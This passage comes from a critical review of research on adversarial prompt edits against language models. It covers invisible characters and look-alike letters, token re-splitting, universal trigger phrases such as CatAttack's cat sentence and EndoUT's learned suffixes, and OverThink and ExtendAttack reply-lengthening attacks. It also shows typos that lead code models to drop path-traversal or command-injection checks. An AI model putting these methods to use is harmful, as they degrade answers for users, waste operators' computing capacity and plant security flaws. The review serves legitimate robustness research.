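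$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

The agreement between the models' rankings of the wordings is 0.16 for the Llama models, 0.10 for the Gemma models and 0.11 for all seven, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Even within a family, how bad a wording was for one model was only very weakly related to how bad it was for another.

Cao and colleagues also could not find a way to recognise the worst wording in advance. They tried perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a model. Unusual wordings led to worse answers on some requests and better answers on nearly as many others. They then trained a small network to predict the better of two wordings from Llama-2-7B's internal values, and its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Finally, they showed models two wordings and asked which would lead them to a better answer. When one was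 the best and the other the worst, Llama-2-70B chose correctly 59% of the time, and the other three models did so 50% to 51% of the time.

These results could mean that each model has its own weak spots, which an attacker can find only by trying many wordings and grading the replies. But the results would look the same if a wording's score depended mainly on luck, because the worst wording would then differ between models and nothing about the prompt would predict it. The small positive correlations suggest that wording has some real effect. To find out how large it is, researchers would need to rerun the best and worst wordings and check whether they still rank best and worst.

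### Characters that a reader cannot see

A reader may notice a typo or an odd paraphrase, but some edits leave no visible trace. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) searched for harmful edits of four kinds: invisible characters, look-alike letters, reorderings and deletions. A reordering uses hidden control characters to display text in a different order from the stored one. A deletion adds a character and then a backspace that hides it.

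Replacing just the first "a" in "paypal" with a look-alike Cyrillic letter made Google Translate render the name in Russian as "папа", meaning "father". In another example, the screen showed "Send money to account 1234", but the stored text contained 4321. The system correctly translated the stored text into French, so the reader would have received 4321 as the account number.

The search needs only the system's output. For translation, it begins with 32 random sets of edits and combines them over at most ten rounds, keeping those that move the output furthest from the original translation. It could make up to five edits per text, and one edit could involve several hidden characters. In one test, a classifier labeled "Oh, what a fool I feel!" as contradicting "I am beyond proud" with 99.8% confidence. After the search hid five zero-width spaces in the first sentence, the confidence for that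 label fell to 0.3%.

Boucher and colleagues tested eight systems on five tasks, including translation and sentiment analysis. They report that one edit could significantly reduce performance and that three could make most of the systems useless.

These results do not transfer directly to current chat models. Language systems of that time often replaced unfamiliar characters with a generic placeholder, which destroyed the information in them. Newer tokenisers usually split such characters into smaller pieces, so the model still receives them in some form. Altıntaş and colleagues measured a much milder average loss of 11% with look-alike letters, but they did not search for the most harmful letters to replace. It is therefore unclear from the two studies how much of the difference is due to the newer tokenisers.

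The four kinds of edit also differ in how easily they spread. Most programs don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker generally has to send a deletion to the model directly. But a user can unknowingly copy invisible characters and look-alike letters from a web page.

### The same text in different tokens

An attacker can even leave every character unchanged and alter only how the text is split into tokens. For example, "revolution" may be a single token but can also be split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*). The tokeniser normally produces only one of these splits, so the model rarely or never sees the others in training.

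Someone who types into a chat window cannot choose how their text is split into tokens, because the tokeniser does it automatically. An attacker would have to run the model or control the software that sends it input. Unusual splittings can also arise by accident. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) point out that developers sometimes remove tokens from a model's vocabulary or replace its tokeniser after training.

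Ghosh and Jyothi measured the effect of randomly splitting text into tokens in 27 languages on six benchmarks. They sampled from all possible splittings and also tested the extreme case of one token per character.

| Model | Average relative drop, random splitting | Average relative drop, one token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

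English was more stable than many other languages. Losses tended to be larger in languages whose words the tokeniser already cuts into many pieces. This helps explain why *Broken Tokens?* found instruction-tuned models surprisingly robust, since the earlier tests that Ghosh and Jyothi build on were mainly in English.

According to *Broken Tokens?*, models treat unusual token splits much like misspelled text. A model without instruction tuning tends to imitate the apparent errors and drift into nonsense, while an instruction-tuned model still replies fluently. Some unusual splits help. For example, grouping the digits of large numbers from the right improved arithmetic by up to 33%.

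Steger and colleagues compared random splittings with searched ones. Their test used multiple-choice questions about the letters inside words, such as counting them. For each question, the search starts from the normal splitting and makes small changes, looking for the splitting *u* that puts the strongest wrong option furthest ahead of the correct one:

$$\max_{u}\Big(\max_{c \neq y} z_c(u) - z_y(u)\Big)$$

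Here *z<sub>c</sub>*(*u*) is the probability the model gives option *c*, and *y* is the correct option. The attacker therefore needs to know the correct answer and the model's probabilities.

A one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for this task scored 94.0% with the normal splitting. Random splittings reduced its accuracy to 64.2%, and splittings chosen by a search reduced it to 6.1%. The number of extra cuts differed between the two tests, so the 58-point difference is only a rough estimate of the search's effect.

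The task also makes the model look more fragile than it would be on ordinary questions, because how a word is split matters most when the question is about its letters. With random splittings, a larger, eight-billion-parameter Llama model lost 13.6 points on the letter task but only 1.9 to 7.4 points on six general English benchmarks. A search would probably increase those losses too, but the drop to 6.1% on the letter task is a poor guide to how much they would grow.

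## Can one added phrase spoil the answers to many questions?

The searches for harmful typos and wordings produced a separate edit for each question, so an attacker had to see the question first. An attacker who writes a web page or a prompt template doesn't know what users will ask, so they would need a trigger, a fixed piece of text that makes the answers worse when added to many different prompts. Finding one may take a long search, but anyone can then copy it without access to the model.

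Researchers have found strong triggers for old text classifiers and small chat models. The evidence that triggers also work on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, is much weaker than its publicity suggests.

### Three words in front of a film review

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted the idea from research on images. They looked for the trigger *t* that makes a chosen wrong label *ỹ* as likely as possible, averaged over all the texts *x* in a dataset:

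$$t^* = \arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\big]$$

Here *f*(*t*; *x*) is the classifier's output when the trigger *t* precedes the text *x*, and the loss 𝓛 is low when the classifier confidently gives the wrong label. This differs from an ordinary attack only in averaging the loss over texts, which favors phrases that work across many texts.

The search starts by placing filler words, such as "the the the", in front of each film review in a batch. The program uses the gradient to estimate how much each word in the vocabulary would lower the loss if it replaced one of the fillers. It tries the most promising words on the batch, keeps the best combinations, moves on to the next position, and repeats with new batches. Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express an opinion, because adding a word like "amazing" would legitimately change a review's sentiment.

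The resulting phrase for positive reviews was "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to the front of positive reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word lowered it to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%. The phrase is obvious nonsense, but it doesn't describe the film, so the correct label stays the same.

A second experiment is a less convincing test of harmless edits. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When Wallace and colleagues put "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model's accuracy on sentences that did follow dropped from 89.5% to 0.03%. But "nobody" is a negative word, and a reader might also take "Nobody a man is outdoors" for a garbled denial. The triggers for sentences that did contradict the first contained no negative words, and they lowered accuracy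 by only 8 to 19 points on average.

Both tests required white-box access only during the search. Wallace and colleagues left one sentence-pair model out of the search, and the trigger "nobody" still reduced its accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5%. The models had all learned from the same dataset, and the triggers matched known biases in it, which helps explain why they worked so well across models.

The method does not seem to carry over to chat models. Wu and colleagues used it as a comparison when testing four small chat models, and scores rose by an average of 0.4 points. The method is designed to produce a particular output, not worse answers in general, so these tests show whether its triggers worsen answers as a side effect.

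### Irrelevant remarks in mathematics problems

Other researchers have tested whether models can ignore information they don't need. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems, and in 2024 the GSM-NoOp test added remarks that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. These sentences are usually written for a particular problem, so they are not triggers. In the swan problem, such a sentence might be "The next lake has 9 young swans."

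*DAGGER* (2026) reports how much such distractors lower accuracy on mathematics problems in Bengali. The small model Qwen 2.5 3B had the largest loss, 40.7 points. With worked examples in the prompt and written-out reasoning, its accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Llama 3 8B lost only 3.2 points on another set, but it had solved just 26.4% of the problems without distractors, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

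The most harmful distractors gave a quantity for something related to the subject of the problem, as the second lake does. With these distractors, error rates ranged from 46% to 94% across the groups of models. A model that makes this error has used a number that belongs to the wrong thing, a mistake pupils also make.

Reasoning models were less affected but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 points. They also used about five times as many tokens as standard models. Their losses are a useful comparison for CatAttack, whose phrases must work on any problem and so can't mention details of a particular one, such as swans or lakes.

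### How CatAttack found its phrases

CatAttack is an automated search for irrelevant phrases that make reasoning models fail at mathematics. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) wanted to attack the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Its long reasoning makes each attempt slow and expensive, so they searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same family that answers without such reasoning.

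For each problem, GPT-4o received the question, the correct answer and any earlier failed attempts. It added text before or after the question, under instructions to leave the original wording alone, and then checked its own version for changes in meaning. V3 answered the new version, and a judge model compared the reply with the correct answer. This repeated until V3 got the problem wrong, for up to 20 attempts. Rajeev and colleagues then gave R1 the versions that V3 got wrong, and people checked those that R1 also got wrong.

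| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Sampled from several collections | 2,000 |
| V3 solved the original | 1,618 |
| V3 failed on an edited version | 574 |
| R1 failed on the same version | 114 |
| People judged the meaning unchanged (60%) | About 68 |
| R1's answer also differed from the human solution (about 80% of those) | About 55 |

The last two rows apply the paper's percentages to the 114 problems, which leaves about 55 valid successes, or 3% of the 1,618 problems that entered the search. The human check removed 40% of the apparent successes on R1 because the edits had changed the problems, despite the instructions and the self-criticism. Word-substitution attacks had the same weakness.

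Chance may also have produced many of the 574 failures on V3. A model that randomly fails each problem 2% of the time will fail at least once in 20 attempts on 33% of problems, and CatAttack succeeded on 35%. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to ask V3 each unedited question up to 20 times too. R1's failures are better evidence, because the version of each question it received was chosen before R1 was tested on it.

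From the successes on R1, Rajeev and colleagues picked three additions that did not depend on the problem:

- advice to save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments
- the remark "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives"
- the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

Only the cat sentence is plainly irrelevant to every problem. The saving advice can look like part of a problem about money. In one example, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month, and takes ten months to recover the opening cost. Her monthly revenue must be $4,000, but V3 answered $4,625 when the advice was added. She would need exactly that much if she saved 20% of her monthly profit, so the model probably treated the advice as a condition, and a careful student might also wonder whether it was one.

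The question about 175 is a misleading hint. R1 solved a geometry problem correctly without the hint, finding a length of 61. When the hint was added, R1 reached a contradiction in its working, noted the suggested answer of around 175, and gave 175. This resembles giving in to a user's suggestion more than being distracted by an irrelevant fact.

### Where the "300%" comes from

To test the three phrases, Rajeev and colleagues drew 225 problems from nine collections and added each phrase to the end of every problem. They ran the original and edited versions repeatedly on R1 and on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. R1 got 1.5% of the original problems wrong. With the phrases added, it got 4.5% wrong, counting a problem as wrong if any of the three phrases led to a wrong answer.

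R1's likelihood of a wrong answer rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, an increase of 200%, although the abstract reports more than 300%. The relative increase is large because R1 rarely failed to begin with. The absolute increase is only three percentage points, or about seven problems in 225.

Pooling the phrases inflates the number further. The combined rate gives the model three chances to fail, while the 1.5% appears to be the average for a single attempt. Suppose the phrases had no effect at all and R1 failed at random on 1.5% of attempts, with every problem equally risky. It would then fail at least once in three attempts on

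$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

of the problems, almost exactly the reported 4.5%. The next table converts the paper's multiples into error rates and adds this comparison. It assumes that the results follow the order in which the paper lists the phrases.

| | R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| **Original problem** | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| **With the saving advice** | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| **With the cat sentence** | 1.5% | 3.5% |
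| **With the question about 175** | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| **Wrong with any of the three** | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| **Three attempts with no phrase** | Up to 4.4% | Up to 8.2% |

The last row is an upper limit. Models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so three attempts at the original would probably catch fewer failures than that row shows. The phrases may have had some effect, but the combined rate can't show how much. A fair control would run the original problem three times for every set of three phrases.

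The rates for single phrases don't have this flaw. R1's error rate doubled with the question about 175, and the distilled model's nearly doubled with the saving advice. Averaged over the three phrases, R1's error rate was about 2.4%, less than one percentage point above its original rate. But these differences come from a handful of problems, and the worst phrase was different for each model. The paper also describes some collections of problems as more vulnerable than others, but the worst of them had at most four or five failures.

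The paper takes its title from the cat sentence, and its abstract claims that adding this sentence to any mathematics problem more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. In the results, the sentence left R1's error rate unchanged and raised the distilled model's by about a quarter. The claim fails even if the columns are in a different order, because no single phrase more than doubled either model's error rate. These figures come from the paper's first version, dated March 2025, which Rajeev and colleagues revised that July.

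The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* also repeated the pooled figure without mentioning that it was pooled. It reported that simple phrases such as the one about cats triple the error rates of advanced reasoning models. A reader would reasonably conclude that the cat sentence alone does this.

CatAttack shows that someone can search on a cheaper model and find phrases worth trying on a more expensive one. Half of the versions that fooled V3 also fooled the distilled model, and a fifth fooled R1. But the paper supports an increase of only about one percentage point in a reasoning model's error rate from an irrelevant sentence, and possibly no increase from the well-known sentence about cats.

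### A phrase that blocks the model's first word

Wu and colleagues report much larger losses from fixed phrases. Their method, EndoUT, searches for phrases that stop the target model from starting its reply as it normally would. The search never checks whether an answer is right.

For an ordinary instruction *u*, let *ŷ* be the token with which the model is most likely to begin. The score of an added phrase *z* is the fall in the logarithm of that token's probability:

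$$r(z; u) = \log p(\hat{y} \mid u) - \log p(\hat{y} \mid u + z)$$

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France begins its reply with "The" 80% of the time. If adding a phrase after the question cuts this to 2%, the phrase's score is log(0.80/0.02) = log 40, or about 3.7. A phrase that leaves the probability at 80% scores zero. A high score doesn't always mean a worse answer, since the model might now begin with "Paris" and be just as correct.

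A second, smaller model (Qwen3-1.7B) writes the phrases. It reads an instruction from a public collection of 14,824 and writes a phrase of up to 32 tokens. The program adds the phrase to the end of the instruction and scores the phrase. Reinforcement learning then makes the small model more likely to write phrases that score well. After training, the model writes one phrase for each instruction, and the program keeps only the highest-scoring phrase. Wu and colleagues chose one phrase for each target model this way before running any benchmarks.

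The winning phrases scored between 33 and 62. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, even a score of 33 means that the phrase made the normal first token more than a hundred trillion times less likely. The target model would then almost never begin its reply in the usual way on the instruction for which the small model wrote the phrase.

They then added each phrase to every question in nine benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, everyday reasoning, truthfulness and following instructions. Scores fell by an average of 40.2 percentage points, or about 65% of the original score. The loss was largest on ARC's science questions (62.4 points) and smallest on MATH-500 (25.0 points), a harder mathematics set on which the models' original scores were lower. Scores fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

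This result avoids CatAttack's problems with chance and pooling. Each model received a single phrase, the phrase was fixed before the test, and the losses are far too large to come from random variation between runs. The search also did not use the benchmark questions, so the program could not have tuned the phrase to them.

### How much depends on the search

The loss averaged 40.2 points, but it varied widely between the four models and depended on which model wrote the phrases. Wu and colleagues repeated the search with five other models as writers, including the target model. The table gives the loss with the usual writer, the range over all six, and the most common kinds of bad answer among those sorted by hand.

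| Target model | Loss, usual writer | Range over six writers | What most of the bad answers were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.5 points | 8.5 to 66.5 | Cut down to almost nothing (88%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45.9 points | 1.1 to 47.7 | In a format the scoring program couldn't read (63%), or cut down to almost nothing (36%) |
| Mistral-7B | 27.9 points | 10.1 to 33.3 | Rambling about something else (97%) |
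| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 points | 2.7 to 34.2 | Wrong but well formed (61%) |

All 24 combinations of writer and target lowered the average score, which is good evidence that harmful phrases don't depend on one particular search. But the average loss over the 24 is 22.8 points, not 40.2. Qwen was the only target for which the usual writer found the most harmful phrase. A search that finds only a mild phrase therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe, as Wu and colleagues point out. Luck may also explain why a search finds a very harmful phrase.

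Allowing longer phrases did not always do more harm. Phrases of up to 16 tokens lowered the four models' scores by 20.9 points on average, about half as much as phrases of up to 32. But when Wu and colleagues raised the limit to 64 tokens for Qwen, the loss fell from 66.5 points to 26.1. The higher limit still allows every shorter phrase, so the 64-token search must have missed more harmful ones. Phrases at the start of the prompt or at a random position did less harm than those at the end, with average losses of 25.1 and 27.3 points respectively. Each position had its own search, so luck may explain part of that difference too.

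For each target model, Wu and colleagues also tested the 20 phrases with the highest scores, and all 80 lowered the model's average. But these are not 80 separate discoveries, because the small model had become repetitive. By the end of its training, its ten most common phrases made up 56% to 93% of a sample of 1,000. Each target model's 20 phrases were all different, but many may have been variations on the same few ideas.

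### How the phrases compare with other edits

Wu and colleagues also tested several other methods on the same models and benchmarks. One was a pool of edits from PromptBench, the earlier name of PromptRobust, along with changes to punctuation and spacing. After seeing the scores, they picked the most harmful edit for each model and benchmark. Even with this selection, the edits lowered scores by only 6.5 points on average, about a sixth of EndoUT's loss. This is the study's closest measure of the effect of subtle edits. Among the other phrases placed in the user's message, GCG's jailbreaking suffixes did the most harm, lowering scores by 24.3 points, although they were not designed to spoil ordinary answers.

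Wu and colleagues also wrote a pool of instructions by hand, asking for things such as a different length or format, more caution or some distraction, and again picked the worst one each time. Scores fell by 12.1 points on average, but by 34.3 on the school mathematics of GSM8K and only 1.4 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. An openly stated instruction about how to reply can evidently lower a mathematics score sharply without any search. One possible reason is that a model told to be brief can't write out its working.

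This raises a doubt about EndoUT's phrases, because the search does not check whether they change what the user is asking for. It rewards the small model for any short phrase that changes how the reply begins. An instruction to answer in one word would do that very well, but it would also change a request for worked mathematics into a different request, making it a prompt injection rather than a meaning-preserving edit. Such an instruction could explain the large share of very short answers from Qwen and Gemma, though there are other possible explanations.

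Wu and colleagues plan to share the phrases only with vetted researchers, which is a sensible precaution but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how harmless the phrases look. Thirty-two tokens is roughly two dozen English words. Most people would notice that much text at the end of their own question, but they might miss it in a long web page or in a template they never read.

The method is also limited in practice because it needs the target model's next-token probabilities and produces a separate phrase for each target. All four targets are small models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show how a much larger or newer model would respond.

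The size of the drop in quality is also a poor guide to how easily users would notice it. Llama had the smallest average drop of the four models, but most of its bad answers looked normal, while most of Qwen's were almost empty.

### Answers that take longer and cost more

An added phrase can also leave the answer correct but make it needlessly long. Reasoning models are more prone to this than other models because how much they reason varies from prompt to prompt.

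Rajeev and colleagues compared the length of each reply with and without CatAttack's phrases. The table gives the share of replies that exceeded the original length by a given factor.

| Model | More than 1.5 times as long | More than twice as long | More than 4 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

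The paper's introduction claims that the phrases double the length of replies at least 16% of the time. This holds for the two DeepSeek models but not for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. For the OpenAI models, the paper reports only reply length, not whether the answers got worse.

These rates also need a control, because the length of a reasoning model's working varies between runs, and some replies would double in length even without an added phrase. Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often that happened. In the geometry problem with the hint about 175, R1's reply grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420, and it returned to the hint in its working after its own attempts failed. A phrase could plausibly add length this way, but one example isn't enough to tell how common this is.

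Other attacks are designed to make the model's output longer. OverThink (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) hides a difficult but harmless puzzle in the text that a model retrieves, with an instruction to solve it before answering. According to Rajeev and colleagues, it made models such as R1 and o1 produce up to 46 times as many tokens. In *ExtendAttack*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a capable model can recognise the puzzle as out of place and ignore it, while a weaker one may forget the user's question.

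Their own method puts the extra work in the question itself. It replaces some letters with their character codes, each written in a randomly chosen number base, and adds a note explaining how to decode them. The letter "d", for example, has the code 100, which is 1210 in base 4. The model has to decode these letters before it can read the question, and it can't reuse one rule because the bases vary.

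The next table compares the two methods. Each cell gives the average reply length in tokens, then the accuracy. HumanEval and BigCodeBench are programming tests, and AIME is a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students.

| Model and test | Original | OverThink | ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, HumanEval | 769 (97.6%) | 951 (97.0%) | 2,153 (97.6%) |
| o3-mini, HumanEval | 839 (97.0%) | 9,200 (95.7%) | 2,999 (96.3%) |
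| QwQ-32B, BigCodeBench | 4,535 (63.3%) | 12,818 (15.3%) | 8,891 (64.0%) |
| o3, AIME 2024 | 8,571 (90.8%) | 9,275 (85.0%) | 11,798 (86.7%) |

On HumanEval, ExtendAttack made o3's replies 2.8 times as long and increased the waiting time from 17 seconds to 36, without reducing accuracy. On AIME, where o3 already writes thousands of tokens, the replies grew by only 38%, and accuracy fell by about four points. AIME has just 30 questions, so the drop could be due to chance.

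Zhu and colleagues present their method as the better compromise between lengthening replies and keeping them accurate. The results support this for QwQ-32B on BigCodeBench, where OverThink reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 15.3%. They support it less for o3-mini on HumanEval, where OverThink made replies eleven times as long and reduced accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

Both methods change the prompt more obviously than a typo or a stray remark would. OverThink gives the model another task, and ExtendAttack fills the question with conspicuous codes. Zhu and colleagues call their attack stealthy because the answers stay correct, so someone who sees only the reply wouldn't notice it. They are mainly concerned with an attacker who sends such prompts to a free service to use up its computing capacity. That attacker writes the prompts, so there is no user to hide the changes from.

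## What happens to code, medical answers and other practical work?

Readers can see when an edit to a prompt makes the answer needlessly long, but other faults are easier to miss. A program can do what its user asked and still let an attacker overwrite files. A fluent, polite reply can advise a patient to stay at home when they ought to see a doctor. To find such faults, researchers have to run the generated programs and compare the medical advice with clinicians' judgement.

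### From broken programs to insecure ones

Early research on edited coding prompts tested only whether the generated program still worked. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) describe two well-known examples in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*. ReCode (2023) introduced more than 30 edits to the descriptions, function names, syntax and layout of programming tasks, all meant to preserve the meaning. Two code models of the time, CodeGen and InCoder, were sensitive to them. NLPerturbator surveyed programmers and defined 18 kinds of edit, from keyboard slips and extra spaces to paraphrased sentences. It reported drops of up to 21.2% on HumanEval, though this maximum is a poor guide to the effect of a typical edit.

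Sternfeld and colleagues asked whether small prompt edits also make programs less secure. They used CWEval, a benchmark with 108 combinations of programming language and security weakness. Each task has one test for whether the program works and another for a particular weakness. Both are necessary because a program that does nothing would usually pass the security test.

The researchers edited every token of every prompt in 18 random ways. Six edits changed one character to a random letter, six changed three characters, and six replaced the whole token with one that the model represents similarly. The prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, so each task had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 edited versions. The models wrote their programs at temperature zero. Each model also answered every original prompt three times. The test results differed between runs in only 2 of 324 cases, so random variation can't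 explain much of what follows.

The next table shows how the three main models did on the original prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of programs that worked, then the percentage that both worked and were secure.

| Language | CodeLlama (70B) | DeepSeek-Coder (33B) | Qwen3-Coder (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 15.0 / 10.0 | 50.0 / 21.7 | 61.7 / 33.3 |
| C++ | 41.3 / 19.0 | 54.0 / 22.2 | 71.4 / 52.4 |
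| Go | 40.4 / 14.0 | 36.8 / 15.8 | 63.2 / 38.6 |
| JavaScript | 49.3 / 26.1 | 65.2 / 39.1 | 60.9 / 43.5 |
| Python | 76.0 / 40.0 | 82.7 / 38.7 | 88.0 / 56.0 |

More than half of DeepSeek-Coder's working Python programs were insecure even when the prompt was unedited, so an unlucky typo adds to a problem users of these models already have.

### One letter and a missing check

In one task, the model had to write a Python function that unpacks a tar archive (a single file containing many others) into a chosen folder. The function had to return True if the extraction succeeded and, in the prompt's wording, "otherwise, if any error occurs", just return False.

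Given the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program that checked where each file in the archive would go and stopped if any would land outside the chosen folder. This guards against path traversal, an attack that uses file names such as "../../etc/passwd". Each ".." means "go up one folder", so without the check, whoever made the archive can write files elsewhere on the computer.

One edit replaced the comma after "otherwise" with a capital V, giving "otherwiseV". DeepSeek-Coder then wrote a program that checked whether the archive and the folder existed, then unpacked everything without checking the file names. The program still handles an ordinary archive, so someone who tested it once would probably be satisfied.

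Neither version of the prompt mentions path traversal. The model had added the check without being asked, so a user who reread the edited prompt would find a typo but no missing instruction.

In a second example, Qwen3-Coder had to write a C++ program that lists the contents of a folder named by the user. After an edit changed "path" to "LotY" in the prompt, its code pasted the folder name into a command line instead of passing it separately to the listing program. Anyone who entered "tmp && echo hacked!" as the folder name could then run the second part as a command. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the edit removed a cue that the folder name was untrusted. But the words "user-provided" were still in the prompt, so this explanation is a guess.

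### How often it happens, and where in the prompt

The researchers did not select these edits for their effect, but their main charts count the tasks in which at least 10 edits changed the result. Ten edits are about half of one percent of a task's versions, so a task can count as affected even if a random typo would almost never harm the result. For example, many Python tasks were affected, but few of the edits to each one changed the result. Go had fewer affected tasks, but edits changed their results much more often.

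Overall, the edits did more harm than good, especially to CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Qwen3-Coder was the most robust of the three. In a supplementary test, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder was often more robust than the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss. The results were similar at a temperature of 0.8, where the researchers generated ten programs from each prompt and used a statistical test to separate the edit's effect from chance.

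One wrong letter did about as much damage as a replaced token, which suggests that lost meaning is not the main cause. It may still contribute, since replacing a token can change the prompt's meaning, and Sternfeld and colleagues don't report checking for this.

The position of the edit mattered more. Averaged over tasks, the harm rose through the first third of the prompt, peaked in the middle and fell towards the end. The middle of these prompts contains the task description, so the peak may reflect the content there rather than its position. Individual prompts can also differ from the average, and the harmful V was about a quarter of the way through its prompt. At most positions only a few of the 18 edits changed the result, so the outcome often depended on the exact misspelling.

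Some edits made programs more secure. One Python task was to build a web address from a user ID, and Qwen3-Coder's original program didn't check the ID. When edits damaged the words "user ID" or the example ID "aBc123", the model usually added a check that the ID contained only letters and digits. But in a similar task in C, damaging the worked examples made the model leave out a check it had originally included. An edit to a worked example can make its input and output inconsistent, so some of these edits don't fully preserve the prompt's meaning.

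### Can the model's internal values predict a weakness?

To get a warning before the model writes any code, Sternfeld and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that run on the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the list of values that a layer of the model produces for a token. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the program would both work and be secure.

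The researchers scored the probes by AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve shows how many good cases a classifier finds, and how many bad ones it wrongly accepts, as its threshold for accepting a case changes. The area has a simpler meaning. Let *s* be the probe's score, *x*<sup>+</sup> a random prompt that led to a good program and *x*<sup>−</sup> a random prompt that didn't. Ignoring ties,

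$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big)$$

Suppose two good prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two bad ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The good prompt has the higher score in three of the four good-bad pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe gives 1.

The mean was about 0.70 for each model, but it depended on the kind of weakness:

| Kind of weakness | What a secure program needs | Mean AUC | Examples |
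|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling | An added step that checks or cleans what a user enters | 0.753 | Command injection 0.830, SQL injection 0.780 |
| Secure defaults | A safer setting, such as a longer key or a random value | 0.674 | Predictable salt 0.698, weak cryptography for digital signatures (DSA) 0.584 |

Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model determines a program's overall structure, including whether to add a checking step, before writing any code. The model may determine a setting only when it reaches that point in the code, too late for the probe to detect.

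The difference is plausible but less certain than its p-value of 0.009 implies. The researchers sorted the 18 weaknesses into the two groups by hand, and they describe the groups as clusters of high and low scores. If they had already seen the scores when they chose the groups, the test would exaggerate the difference. They say the grouping needs independent confirmation.

They also conclude that input-handling flaws "can be caught before generation", which goes further than their results support. With an AUC of 0.753, the probe puts about a quarter of pairs in the wrong order. Each probe was also trained and tested on different edited versions of the same prompt, so it may partly have learned which words were damaged. A developer with a new task would need a probe that works on prompts it wasn't trained on.

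### When the prompt leaves something out

A vague request can also lead to insecure code. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote 165 Python tasks covering 33 kinds of security weakness, with four prompts per task. The first prompt reads as if an expert engineer wrote it and gives precise requirements. The second leaves some unusual cases to the programmer's judgement, and the third omits data types, input checks and error handling. The fourth reads as if a beginner wrote it, states only the general aim and sometimes contradicts itself. The prompts are of similar length, and none mentions security.

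Code became less secure as the prompts became less precise. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unsafe assumptions that models make when details are missing. These edits change a prompt's meaning by removing information that a programmer would want. A person given the beginner's prompt might also write an insecure program, but reading "otherwiseV" would not make a person forget to check file names. The dataset also includes two equivalent rewordings of each prompt, so researchers could use it to compare the effect of wording with the effect of missing information.

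### Typos and missing words in health questions

The same distinction matters in medicine. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, compared typos, missing words and homophones (words that sound alike, such as "heel" for "heal"). A GPT model, a Llama model and the older BlueBERT classified the sentiment of tweets and sorted medical abstracts by type of disease. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes.

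The lightest setting altered about 10% of the words in a prompt, and the heaviest altered 30% for homophones and up to 50% for the other edits. Few of these prompts would look normal to a reader. The table shows the results, using a single score for each task.

| Edit | Score rose | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
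| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Missing words did the most harm. In the study's example, the edit shortened "scleral icterus" (yellowing of the whites of the eyes) to "scleral" in a question about a patient. This removed the name of the symptom, so a worse answer doesn't show that the model is sensitive to wording.

Joshi reports that scores improved in 38 of 270 scenarios, or nearly one in seven. That count includes the same result several times, because accuracy, precision, recall and a combination of the last two are separate scenarios. With one score per task, 5 of 72 results improved, or about one in 14.

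At least one apparent improvement is also doubtful. An abstract about gallbladder cancer was labelled "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as a neoplasm (a tumour). When edits damaged the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model gave the expected label. Gallbladder cancer is both a tumour and a disease of the digestive system, so the original answer was arguably right, and the edits only hid the evidence for it.

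### Everyday language and false claims

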